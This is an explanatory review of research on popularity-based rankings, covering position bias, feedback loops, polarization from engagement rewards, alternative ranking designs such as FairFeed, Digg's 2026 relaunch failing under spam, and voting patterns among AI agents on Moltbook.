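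A second theorem shows that the ranking can settle into an order only if, in that order, every item gets votes faster than the item below it. In the researchers' model of a web page, a link's rate of votes is the chance that a visitor looks at its position multiplied by the chance that the link interests the visitor.

Suppose visitors look at first place 50 percent of the time, second place 30 percent and third place 20 percent. Link A interests 60 percent of the people who look at it, B interests 50 percent and C interests 20 percent.

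| Order | Clicks on first, second and third place | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30%, 15%, 4% | yes |
| B, A, C | 25%, 18%, 4% | yes |
| A, C, B | 30%, 6%, 10% | no |
| B, C, A | 25%, 6%, 12% | no |
| C, A, B | 10%, 18%, 10% | no |
| C, B, A | 10%, 15%, 12% | no |

C always ends up last, but A and B can settle in either order. If all three start with no clicks, both orders are possible.

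Larger errors can last on longer lists because the condition compares only neighbors. Suppose a list has ten links, each 8 percent more appealing than the one above it, and each place gets 9 percent more attention than the one below it. No link can overtake its neighbor, so this order can last even though the bottom link is twice as appealing as the top one. Such an order may be very unlikely to arise, since the theorem shows which orders are possible, not how probable they are.

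These results are proved mathematically, but only for a fixed set of items that never age and an endless stream of visitors. They therefore apply less to the front pages of Reddit and Hacker News than to lists that change slowly, such as rankings of products or of old comments.

### When the smaller group wins

In all these models, a weak item beats a better one only by luck. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, found that popularity ranking can also favor some items systematically. If a list contains two kinds of item, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news, the kind with fewer items can attract more clicks in total than it would if it had many.

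Suppose a site ranks four pictures, one of a dog and three of cats. Each place gets twice the attention of the place below it, so the places have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Visitors like cats and dogs equally, so a picture's pull, the chance that they would choose it without a ranking, is 1/2 for the dog and 1/6 for each cat. A picture's share of the clicks is proportional to its pull times the weight of its place.

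If the dog starts in last place, its weighted pull is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, compared with 2 × 1/6 = 0.33 for the cat just above it. The dog gets more clicks and eventually moves up. It moves up from third and second place in the same way, until it is on top and gets 77 percent of all clicks. If there are three dogs and one cat, the cat rises to the top instead and the dogs share the remaining 23 percent. A single dog picture among cats therefore gets more than three times as many clicks as three dog pictures together.

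The example depends on visitors first choosing a kind of picture and then a picture of that kind. If all four pictures had the same chance of being chosen before position had any effect, chance alone would decide the order. A single dog picture among the four would then get a quarter of the clicks on average, and three dog pictures would together get three quarters. People who strongly prefer one kind can also push its few items upward, because all their clicks go to the same small group. Germano and colleagues proved the effect for cases where one kind is clearly in the minority and most people are indifferent, and their simulations showed it under a wider range of conditions.

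They also tested it on 786 people from Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw a list of 20 buttons, each for a picture of a cat or a dog, and clicked one. The cat buttons started at the top. For four groups, each with a different number of dog pictures, the software kept re-sorting the list by clicks. Four matching groups saw the original order throughout.

| Dog pictures out of 20 | Clicks on dogs, fixed order | Clicks on dogs, sorted by clicks |
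|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

In the fixed order, more dog pictures generally meant more clicks on dogs. In the sorted lists, three dog pictures got 71 percent of the clicks and seventeen got 53 percent. About 55 percent of the participants in both groups had called themselves dog people, so a difference in taste doesn't explain the gap. Taste may explain why eight dog pictures did even better than three, since 65 percent of the group shown eight were dog people. When the researchers simulated groups with the same share of dog people, the dogs' share of clicks rose steadily from 47 percent with seventeen dog pictures to 75 percent with three.

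Each list ran only once, with about 100 people. Because early clicks influence later ones, another run might have given a noticeably different result. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect can occur than of its usual size. People also saw each picture only after clicking, so they could choose by category alone. The effect would probably be weaker on a site where each headline has its own appeal.

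Germano and colleagues use the model to warn that if a site bans some of its unreliable news sources, readers who want that kind of news will concentrate on the few that remain. Those few may then rise in the ranking and reach more people than all the unreliable sources did before the ban. The researchers have not tested this on a real site.

### Rewarding likes and personalizing the list

Le Mens, Germano and Gómez later joined a larger group to study rankings that count more than clicks. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues model a platform that can adjust the extra weight of a like or share and the degree to which left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each get their own ranking.

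Every click on an article adds one point to its popularity. If the reader also likes or shares it, the article gets η more points. In the rankings for the other two groups, the software multiplies all of these points by 1 − λ. With η and λ both at 0, everyone sees the same list, sorted by clicks. With η at 100 and λ at 1, a click with a like is worth 101 points in the reader's own group and nothing in the others.

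This model takes its numbers for reader behavior from an experiment, unlike the simulated market of Ciampaglia and colleagues. D'Ignazi and colleagues showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles in random order. The articles in each list covered the same event, which concerned gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change, and each article had a label for its political side. Participants clicked on one article and reported whether they would like or share it on social media.

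Position bias was mild, with each place about 1.09 times as likely to get a click as the one below it. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with the most extreme views would have liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else. With η at 100, the average click is worth about 50 points from an extreme reader and 30 to 40 from a more moderate one, so extreme readers have more influence on the ranking even though every reader clicks only once.

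A second experiment, with 1,534 participants, tested the whole loop. For each topic, the researchers ran three lists with both settings at zero and three with both at their highest values, with about 250 people responding to each list. At the highest values, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20 percent among both left-leaning and right-leaning readers. Clicks on centrist articles fell by 15 to 20 percent. Centrist readers' behavior didn't change significantly. Centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 out of 10 in the shared list, but dropped to 3.9 in the left-leaning readers' lists and 5.5 in the right-leaning readers' lists.

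The articles people clicked on were more extreme on average for all four topics, though the increase wasn't significant for climate change. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning readers' choices grew for every topic except gender policies. Most of these tests treated clicks or short runs of clicks as separate observations. With only three lists per topic and regime, the researchers couldn't test the differences between whole lists.

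The experiment changed both settings at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. In simulations, raising either setting increased both measures, and personalization had the stronger effect. The simulations matched the experiment well where the two could be compared, with a correlation of 0.88 across topics and regimes, but people never used a list with only one setting raised.

Popularity can still follow appeal when reading becomes more extreme. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers like different articles, so separate lists sorted by clicks might match each group's tastes better than a single list. The reward for likes, however, gives extra weight to the readers who press the button most. If their tastes differ from those of the rest of their group, the ranking will reflect their tastes instead of the typical reader's. D'Ignazi and colleagues expect weaker effects where liking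 and sharing are less concentrated among people with extreme views, and suggest testing this on Reddit, Wikipedia and Bluesky.

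## Five orderings of the same stories, and rankings built to weaken the loop

A site chooses the order in which readers see its posts, but it can't change how appealing those posts are. When Lerman and Hogg measured position bias with a list of 100 science stories, they also compared five ways of ordering it. Each participant saw only one order, and nobody saw vote counts.

- Random order: the software shuffled the list for each person. The votes in this group measured each story's appeal.
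- Popularity order: the stories with the most votes came first.
- Latest-vote order: the story that had most recently received a vote came first, however many votes it had in total.
- Fixed order: everyone saw the same list, as on a chronological front page.
- Reversed order: everyone saw the fixed list upside down.

The popularity and latest-vote lists began in the fixed order and changed as votes came in. Lerman and Hogg ran each list twice, as parallel worlds.

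| Order | Users | Votes | Correlation between votes and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 199 | 1,873 | – |
| Latest vote | 286 and 193 | 2,586 and 1,764 | 0.69 and 0.70 |
| Popularity | 174 and 228 | 1,570 and 2,162 | 0.53 and 0.56 |
| Fixed | 217 | 1,978 | 0.36 |
| Reversed | 221 | 1,999 | 0.35 |

The participants earned 12 cents each for recommending stories on important scientific topics, and they cast about nine votes on average. Lerman and Hogg discarded the votes of anyone who recommended more than 20 stories, which removed about 1,100 of the 2,643 people who finished. The people they removed typically spent less than 10 seconds on each vote, compared with 25 seconds for the rest. A live site would have more trouble filtering out careless voters.

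Votes could not move stories in the fixed and reversed lists, so there was no reinforcing loop. Votes still matched appeal poorly, because every reader saw the same stories in the best positions. The match was closer in the popularity order, where votes lifted some appealing stories out of bad starting positions. So a ranking with a feedback loop can reflect readers' tastes better than an arbitrary order that never changes.

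None of these correlations could have reached 1, because the measure of appeal is itself noisy. The average story got about 19 votes in the random group, and chance alone would typically shift a count of that size by about four. The 0.70 for latest-vote order may be close to the highest correlation this experiment could have produced.

Inequality followed a similar pattern. The Gini coefficient was lowest in random order, slightly higher in latest-vote order and much higher in the other three.

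Votes in the parallel worlds also matched far more closely under latest-vote order. For the most appealing quarter of the stories, the correlation was 0.81 between the two latest-vote worlds and 0.34 between the two popularity worlds. With so few stories, 0.34 is not clearly different from zero. The less appealing stories got few votes in any world, so the order did not significantly affect how predictable they were.

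### Why the popularity order froze

After about 50 users, the popularity order hardly changed. By then the stories had about 450 votes in total, and the leading stories were gaining votes faster than most of those below them.

Suppose a story in first place interests 10 percent of the people who look at it, and a story halfway down the list interests 30 percent. Suppose also that every user looks at the first story but only a fifth look at the second, matching the fivefold advantage Lerman and Hogg measured. After 100 more users, the first story gains ten votes and the second gains six, so the second falls further behind even though it is three times as appealing. Since appeal varied by only about a factor of four in this experiment, hardly any story could catch a leader from the middle of the list.

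As van de Rijt argued for Music Lab, a better story could still climb one place at a time. But if it trails the story above it by three votes and gains three more votes than that story per 100 users, it needs 100 users to catch up. Each popularity world had only about 200 users. The order might have kept improving slowly with thousands of users, but most news stories would be stale by then.

Latest-vote order can't freeze in this way, because a story's total has no effect on its place. One vote sends a story to the top, and votes for other stories soon push it down. People cast about nine votes each, so a story stays near the top for only the next few users unless somebody votes for it again. An appealing story returns to the top more often, but an early lucky vote gives it no lasting advantage.

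### Measuring appeal or showing good stories

Latest-vote order gave a better measure of appeal, but popularity order put more of the appealing stories near the top of readers' lists. Lerman and Hogg counted how many of the 20 most appealing stories appeared in the first 20 places of each user's list. Most users had at least eight under popularity order, while most had fewer than eight under latest-vote order. Random order would give about four.

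In latest-vote order, a single vote is enough to put a story on top, so the top stories are mostly ones the last few people liked. Popularity order pools everyone's votes so far, which makes it less sensitive to one person's odd taste. It can still measure appeal poorly even when the top stories are good, because other good stories stay near the bottom with few votes.

A site could get some of both advantages by using different orders at different times. Lerman and Hogg suggest estimating appeal from an initial group of readers and then showing everyone else the most appealing items first. The initial group would see a worse page than later readers.

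### Adding the vote counts

In a follow-up, *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014), Hogg and Lerman showed the vote counts beside the same kind of stories. They used the fixed and latest-vote orders, with two worlds for each, and estimated what position and appeal alone would have produced.

Stories whose displayed counts were in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes, relative to that estimate, as those in the bottom quarter. The most appealing quarter of stories was about three times as appealing as the least appealing quarter, and the most visible quarter of positions got about four times the attention of the least visible. Hogg and Lerman conclude that counts mattered about half as much as position or content. That comparison is loose because only 165 of about 81,000 story displays had a count in the top quarter of the range.

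Visible counts made the votes more unequal, but had no clear effect on how well they matched appeal or how well the worlds agreed.

| | Counts hidden | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with appeal, latest-vote order | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with appeal, fixed order | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Agreement between worlds, latest-vote order | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Agreement between worlds, fixed order | 0.87 | 0.90 |

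None of these differences was statistically significant, though an experiment with two worlds per order could easily miss a moderate one. Hogg and Lerman did not test popularity order with visible counts, the combination most like a vote-ranked site.

Participants who saw counts also put in less effort. They spent about 40 seconds, or 20 percent, less on the task, and those who opened any full stories opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 without counts. After opening a story, they voted for it 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without counts. Hogg and Lerman take this as evidence that the counts changed people's opinions, because the increase also appeared when they compared votes on the same story with and without counts. That comparison rules out a different mix of stories as the cause, but each story may still have been opened by different kinds of readers, since people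 who open fewer stories may open only those they already intend to vote for.

### Rank and quality on r/popular

In their 2025 experiment with screenshots of r/popular, Chan and colleagues also tested whether rank or displayed counts changed people's opinions of the posts. Rank, but not the counts, had clearly affected which posts people wanted to read. In a model that assumed a steady decline with rank, each step down the list lowered a post's odds of selection by 6.6 percent, whether or not the counts were visible. An extra 1,000 upvotes changed the odds by 0.3 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

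After choosing, participants rated six posts from each screenshot on personal relevance, on whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading, and on quality. Neither rank nor counts had a detectable effect on any of these ratings. People's own interests mattered much more. Interest in a post's topic raised the odds of selecting it by 40 percent, and frequent visits to its community about doubled them. Both also raised the quality ratings.

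These results differ from Hogg and Lerman's, but the conditions differed too. The science stories started with no votes, so their vote counts came to set them apart more than the counts on r/popular could. Hogg and Lerman also counted public recommendations, whereas Chan and colleagues asked for private ratings. A story's popularity might lead someone to vote for it without improving their opinion of it.

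If rank changes how many people look at a post but not what they think of it, a site can correct for rank by comparing votes with views.

### Ranking by estimated appeal

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, designed such a ranking for a market like Music Lab. It uses the model by Krumme and colleagues, in which download counts affect only which songs people try. For any order of the songs, the model gives

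expected downloads per listen = sum of (position × pull × download rate) / sum of (position × pull)

Position is how much attention a place in the ranking gets. Pull combines the appeal of a song's title with the song's downloads so far. The download rate is the share of a song's listeners who download it. The software uses the order with the highest expected downloads and recalculates it as new data come in. Fifty songs have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, but a known algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

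Suppose a page has two places, and the first gets twice the attention of the second. Song A has 60 downloads, and 30 percent of its listeners download it. Song B has 40 downloads and a download rate of 60 percent. Leaving out the titles, the two possible orders give these results:

| Order | Downloads of A per 100 listens | Downloads of B per 100 listens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, as in a popularity ranking | 22.5 | 15.0 | 37.5 |
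| B first | 12.9 | 34.3 | 47.1 |

With A first, its lead grows. The new ranking puts B first, and B overtakes A in fewer than 100 listens.

The best order sorts songs by their pull multiplied by the difference between their download rate and the page's average. A song with a below-average download rate gets a negative value, so the more popular it is, the lower it ranks. A very popular song with a low download rate belongs at the bottom, where it distracts the fewest people from songs they would rather download.

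The download rates aren't known in advance, so the software estimates them. Each song starts with ten trial listens, and its estimated rate is its total downloads divided by its total listens. If 4 of the 10 trial listeners and 50 of the next 90 listeners download a song, the estimate is 54 percent. A good position adds listens as well as downloads, so it doesn't inflate the rate.

Abeliuk and colleagues tested the method in 400 simulations, each with 50 songs and 20,000 listens. It produced substantially more downloads than popularity ranking, and showing the counts increased the gain. It also made success more predictable. When song titles were unrelated to quality, the best song always got the most downloads, about ten times as many as any other. When the best songs were given the least attractive titles, one of the four best still won each time. Under popularity ranking, much weaker songs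 sometimes became hits.

They also proved that once the download rates are known, the expected downloads per listen never fall as the counts build up. This ranking with visible counts therefore gets at least as many downloads, on average, as any ranking that hides the counts.

But the method doesn't always find the best song. If the best song's title is so unattractive that the song would get fewer downloads in first place than a rival would in second, the rival wins. Suppose the best song has a title pull of 0.1 and a download rate of 90 percent, while a rival has 0.5 and 60 percent. With the same two places, the best song's value in first place is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the rival's value in second is 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

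Listeners lose little under this method, because the trials would take up only 500 of the 20,000 listens, or 2.5 percent. The other musicians lose more, because the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was even higher than under popularity ranking. The method mostly directs the reinforcing loop toward better songs rather than weakening it. A news site would need more trials, because new stories keep arriving and each one needs its own test readers.

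The simulations use the same model of listeners as the ranking does, so they test the method under the conditions that suit it best. If visible counts also make people more likely to download a song after hearing it, as Hogg and Lerman's results suggest for science stories, they would inflate a popular song's download rate.

After studying simulated listeners, Abeliuk and colleagues tested people in a 2017 experiment. They used a market of science stories created for the study, not a working site, and varied both the ranking and the visibility of earlier ratings. They found that social influence did not inherently make success unpredictable.

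Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, applied a simpler correction on the online shop Zalando, adjusting for position bias. Customers' attention spread more evenly over the products, with no loss in engagement or in the company's financial measures. They note that such a correction doesn't always make a ranking detectably more relevant in the short term, so its main benefit may go to overlooked products.

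### Giving places to untested items

Somebody has to look at each item before its appeal can be estimated. Pandey, Roy and colleagues worked on this problem for search engines, where new pages rank low because few people have visited them, and so get few visits. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (2005), they cite an earlier simulation in which a good page took over 60 times longer to become widely known under popularity ranking than through browsing alone.

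Pandey and colleagues' method keeps one list of visited pages, sorted by popularity, and another of unvisited pages, in random order. The software fills the results from the top, each time taking the next unvisited page with a fixed probability and the next popular page otherwise. They recommend a probability of 10 percent, starting at either first or second place. Starting at second place leaves the top result unchanged.

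In their model, a page at rank r gets visits in proportion to 1/r^1.5, so first place gets about 39 percent of all visits on a list of 10,000 pages. Untested pages get 10 percent of visits if the randomly filled places start at first place, but about 6 percent if they start at second.

Most of the time, an untested page will be worse than the one it displaced, and readers who visit it will be worse off. But the few good new pages become popular much sooner, and readers benefit from them for as long as the pages last. In simulations with 10,000 pages, 1,000 daily visits and an average page life of 18 months, the gain outweighed the loss, so the average visit went to a better page. Established pages got somewhat fewer visits than before.

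Random places helped more when pages lived longer, because a good page had more time to make up for the effort of finding it and fewer new pages competed for those places. They made little difference when there were enough visitors to find the good pages anyway.

Both reasons count against the method on Hacker News. Stoddard's sample had about 5,000 new stories in two weeks, or roughly one every four minutes. If the site reserved one front-page place for new stories and divided the time equally, each would get about four minutes. By Social Protocols' estimates, a story in tenth place gets about one upvote in that time. A single vote can't separate good stories from weak ones, which may help explain why the site's trial of random placement mostly promoted weak stories. A short list chosen by people, such as the site's second-chance pool, allows a longer test of each story.

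Pandey and colleagues also tried a version of their method with real readers. They built a site of jokes and quotations that attracted 962 volunteers over 45 days. Each visitor belonged permanently to one of two groups. Both groups had 1,000 items at a time, and each item expired after at most 30 days, when a new one of similar quality replaced it. One group saw the items ranked by number of "funny" votes. The other saw the same kind of ranking, except that items nobody in the group had viewed appeared in random order from 21st place down.

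During the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60 percent higher in the group with random places. The random places must have done readers little harm, since they did not affect the top 20. Visits on the joke site fell with rank almost exactly as in the model, so only about 15 percent of them went beyond 20th place.

The result probably overstates what most sites could gain. When items had equal votes, the site put older ones first, so a new joke in the ordinary ranking started below every older joke that had no votes. Reddit and Hacker News, by contrast, have a page for new posts. Each group's ranking also developed only once, so a few lucky jokes near the top could have affected the result. The experiment didn't test the recommended 10 percent rule.

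Other live systems have shuffled items that software had already selected. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) studied ten million recommendations of related articles, some shown in random order, in a digital library and a reference manager. They found that clicks depended strongly on rank. This kind of shuffling gives a site the data it needs to correct for position.

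Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for r/popular, where Reddit could shuffle the top few posts. Readers would lose a consistent order but still see posts that many people liked. Shuffling would reduce the advantage of first place but wouldn't help posts that never reached the top.

### FairFeed and Munich's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Munich set aside €1 million in 2025 and received 1,043 proposals. Officials accepted 459 for display on the city's website, where residents could "like" them. The 20 proposals with the most likes went to a final vote. Few people would look through 459 proposals, so the order of the list could affect which ones the city funded.

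Residents could sort the list by number of comments, a form of popularity ranking that is easy to manipulate. Hausladen (2026) found in *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* that 69 percent of the 2025 proposals had no comments. In 2026, a single account wrote about 40 percent of all comments, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

Hausladen's alternative, FairFeed, leaves likes and comments out of the order. It gives each proposal a score for each resident:

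score = topic match + boost − 1.5 × rejections / (highest number of rejections + 1)

The topic match is 1 if the proposal fits the resident's stated interests and 0.3 if it doesn't. The boost is 0.5 for proposals people have seen less than half as often as the average proposal, and 0 for the rest. Residents can also reject a proposal, but only after supporting two others. The table assumes that the most rejected proposal has 39 rejections.

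| Proposal | Match | Boost | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, seldom seen, no rejections | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
| On topic, often seen, no rejections | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Off topic, seldom seen, no rejections | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| On topic, often seen, 20 rejections | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The boost damps the feedback loop because a proposal loses it once enough people have seen the proposal, whether or not they liked it. Popularity no longer decides which proposals people see, but it still decides which ones reach the final vote, where FairFeed counts supporters minus rejections.

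Hausladen tested the design in a simulation with 459 proposals and 7,134 residents, the number who took part in 2025. Each simulated resident arrives to support one proposal and then browses others. The table shows how many proposals got at least half of an equal share of views, and how many proposals the average resident supported beyond the first.

| Order | Proposals with enough views | Further proposals supported |
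|---|---|---|
| FairFeed | 100% | 1.4 |
| Random | 98% | about 0.7 |
| Newest first | 7–8% | about 0.7 |
| Most comments first | 7–8% | about 0.7 |

Ignoring popularity seems to explain why FairFeed spread views evenly, but not why residents supported more proposals. Random order also ignores popularity and spread views almost as evenly, yet residents supported no more proposals than with the list sorted by comments. The extra support must come largely from matching proposals to residents' topics. It is also partly built into the simulation, because residents are more likely to support proposals on their own topic, and FairFeed puts those first. It would be fairer to compare FairFeed with a ranking that sorts the proposals on each resident's topic randomly or by popularity.

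The simulated residents lost almost nothing from the boost because FairFeed could promote neglected proposals from the same topic. Each of the ten topics had about 46 proposals, and people looked at only about ten. Real interests may be narrower. If the same proposals were split into 100 topics, each would have fewer than five, and residents would soon reach ones they didn't care about.

Rejections improved the simulated shortlist. When residents used them at a modest rate, the average quality of the top 20 rose from 0.41 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, only 14 of the proposals had quality scores based on real outcomes, and the simulation generated the rest. The shortlist also became 21 percent less divisive, which could mean FairFeed removed bad ideas or suppressed legitimate disagreements. Hausladen says only a study with real people can show which.

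Rejections also made cheating easier. Without them, an attacker needed about 36 verified identities to get a weak proposal onto the shortlist. An attacker who could also reject rival proposals needed only about 25. Either way, cheating is much harder than in Munich's comment ranking, where one person can post any number of comments.

No city has used FairFeed yet. Hausladen has built a prototype of the sign-up screens and plans to test it with people. In the prototype, a language model turns a resident's description of their interests into topics to show or avoid. Random order was already the default in Munich in 2025 and on every other site Hausladen checked that runs the same software, so residents there saw a popularity ranking only if they chose one.

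## Digg's 2026 relaunch and Moltbook: when software votes

All of these rankings rely on votes coming from people who looked at an item and liked it. Automated accounts can vote without doing either. Digg's 2026 relaunch as a vote-ranked site failed partly for this reason.

Digg founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought the Digg brand back with other investors in 2025 and opened a public beta on January 14, 2026. The original Digg listed its front-page stories by time, but the new one closely resembled Reddit, with upvotes, downvotes and communities, according to Popular Science's *Digg is back to take on Reddit*. As safeguards, Digg planned to publish its ranking algorithm and its moderators' decisions, according to iPhone in Canada's *Digg Makes a Comeback* (2026). It also planned to check that activity was authentic with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to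 prove something without revealing the private information behind it.

The beta lasted two months. TechSpot (2026) dates the shutdown to March 14, but Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) already had reader comments on the afternoon of March 13. 9to5Mac reported that Digg's home page displayed a letter from its chief executive, Justin Mezzell.

In Digg's letter *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Mezzell wrote that spammers arrived within hours. They had noticed that links from Digg could still raise a site in Google's search results. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but "none of it was enough." Mezzell concluded that a site whose votes and comments can't be trusted has lost its foundation.

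The letter doesn't include Digg's total number of accounts or the number of false votes it found, so we can't tell how badly those votes distorted the ranking. Spammers who only wanted a link on the site also didn't need votes.

Mezzell gave other reasons too. Digg had underestimated how loyal people were to their existing communities elsewhere, and it had not found "product-market fit", meaning a product that enough people wanted. In a post on X that The Daily Dot quotes, Digg gave only the last reason for the staff cuts. The problems probably made each other worse, since a fixed number of false votes influences a site more when it has few real voters.

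Rose returned full-time in April and shared a link to a new Digg on May 8. It collects news, starting with AI, and aims to "track the most influential voices in a space", according to an email to testers quoted in *Digg tries again, this time as an AI news aggregator* (2026). Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the site follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, whom Digg chose using data on who follows whom on X. Creating thousands of Digg accounts therefore no longer helps a spammer. But a person's following on X depends partly on earlier popularity, so the new Digg may have moved the reinforcing loop from stories to people.

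### Why early false votes do more harm than late ones

In a plain poll, a false vote counts once. In a reinforcing loop, it also affects the votes that follow.

Suppose posts A and B are equally good and start with one vote each. Someone adds eight false votes for A, and then 1,000 honest people vote. In the poll, the honest voters ignore the counts and split evenly on average. In the loop, each honest voter chooses a post with probability equal to its current share of the votes, as in the Pólya urn. The table shows A's average share at the end.

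| Eight false votes for A | Plain poll | Reinforcing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the honest votes | 50.4% | 90% |
| After the honest votes | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Before, then deleted at the end | 50% | 89.9% |

The false votes give A nine of the first ten votes, and in an urn model A's share, averaged over many runs, stays at 90 percent. Even after a very large number of honest votes, B would finish ahead in only about one run in 500.

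Deleting the false votes afterward removes them from the count but doesn't undo the feedback they caused, because about 900 honest people have already voted for A. Banning an account therefore helps much more if the site does it before other people see the account's votes.

Real readers don't follow the crowd this closely. A planted upvote on Reddit added only about three points on average, and van de Rijt found that weak items with a false lead usually lose ground over time. But a news post may be out of date before enough people have voted to correct its ranking. Some ranking formulas, such as Reddit's old "hot" formula, also give early votes extra weight. The front page has few places, so a post that gets there through false votes takes readers away from another.

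### A forum for software

Moltbook, which launched in late January 2026, works like Reddit, but its members are AI agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do and act without a person approving each step. The agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts. Humans can read the site but are not supposed to take part.

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment on a post or write its own, and then moves on to other tasks. Since early February, the checklist has included an instruction to return every 30 minutes.

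Three studies measured what happened to posts and votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for signs that votes reflected the content of posts, and compared activity before and after Moltbook changed its instructions. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) mapped who commented on whose posts and measured inequality between accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) fitted the kinds of curves that researchers had earlier fitted to Reddit and Twitter.

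| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | January 28 – February 8 | 20,040 | 192,410 | 15,083 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | January 27 – March 9 | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | about 121,000 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | January 27 – October 6 | 4,189,979 | 19.6 million | 184,909 |

All three papers use Moltbook's public data interface and cover its first twelve days, so they are not independent tests. Those days were also unusual, since weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90 percent.

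### How quickly posts faded

De Marzo and colleagues measured the slowdown in comments with the method Asur and colleagues used on Twitter, comparing each post's total comments at 30-minute intervals. The growth rate fell as a power of the post's age, with a fitted exponent of −1.23, so the rate at ten hours was about a seventeenth of the rate at one hour. The exponent for Twitter topics was close to −1.

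As with Twitter topics, the curve measures relative growth, which falls roughly as 1/t even when comments arrive at a steady rate. It therefore doesn't by itself show that a ten-hour-old post gets new comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post, which is how De Marzo and colleagues interpret it. An exponent of −1.23 is steep enough to suggest that comments do arrive more slowly as a post ages, but it doesn't show how much more slowly.

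The paper's appendix has clearer evidence, including data on votes. Among about 740,000 posts followed for at least three days, the average post had received 99.4 percent of its three-day upvotes and 98.3 percent of its three-day comments after one day. The researchers checked these posts once a day, so the data can't show how voting slowed within the first day.

People stop voting on old posts partly because they have already seen them. This may matter less for agents. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) point out in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* that agents' memory files usually don't hold a full record of what they have read. Agents seem more likely to stop voting on old posts because new ones push them out of view, since even in October agents were adding about 10,000 posts a day. However, no public data show which posts an agent saw.

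On Moltbook, posts with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, while on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the agents' checklist included commenting but, at least until about March 1, not upvoting. This could explain why upvotes were scarce, but De Marzo and colleagues note that a general reluctance to upvote would reduce votes on small and large discussions alike. They also tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, arguments in the comments or an earlier end to voting could explain why upvotes grew more slowly than comments, and none did.

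### Why the Gini values differ

Price and colleagues report that upvotes were spread less evenly across accounts than posts were, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes received and 0.601 for posts written. The top 1 percent of accounts received 97 percent of the upvotes.

The Gini coefficient for posts seems to include the third of accounts that commented but never posted. If so, the coefficient among accounts with at least one post was only about 0.41. Either way, a few prolific authors can't explain why upvotes were so concentrated.

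Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated three other coefficients, for which their text and the caption of their figure give different values.

| What the coefficient compares | Text | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes per post | 0.776 | 0.779 |
| Upvotes per agent | 0.901 | 0.931 |
| Karma per agent | 0.966 | 0.935 |

Karma is an agent's reputation score, which is supposed to come from other agents' votes.

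Adding up votes by author rather than by post can change the Gini coefficient even if no vote changes. Suppose four posts have 30, 30, 20 and 20 votes, which gives a coefficient of 0.10. If one agent wrote the first three posts and another wrote the last, the agents have 80 and 20 votes, and the coefficient is 0.30. If each agent wrote one post with 30 votes and one with 20, the coefficient is 0. On Moltbook, the coefficient was higher for agents than for posts, so successful posts must have been concentrated among certain agents.

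This doesn't explain why upvotes per account had a coefficient of 0.992 in one study and 0.90 to 0.93 in the other, but a few enormous vote counts probably do. When Price and colleagues left out the 16 accounts with the most upvotes, their coefficient fell to 0.837. Their most popular post had 886,840 upvotes, while no post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had more than 7,858, even though that data covers the same days and more.

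The upvote totals also conflict, since Price and colleagues' averages imply more than 4 million upvotes on about 20,000 posts, but Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only 3.2 million on 1.3 million posts. Moltbook may have removed votes or posts between the two collections, or the second may have missed the posts with the most upvotes. The coefficient of 0.992 therefore describes one early sample, not Moltbook in general.

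### What predicted votes

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that simple features of a post's text hardly predicted its upvotes. The correlation was 0.063 for word count and 0.018 for whether the post contained a link. The correlation for the number of comments was 0.317, which accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in upvotes.

The researchers attribute this to a reinforcing loop in which early upvotes move a post up the feed, where it gets more comments and upvotes. This is plausible, but a correlation between final upvote and comment counts doesn't show which came first. A post that agents found interesting would get more of both even without such a loop.

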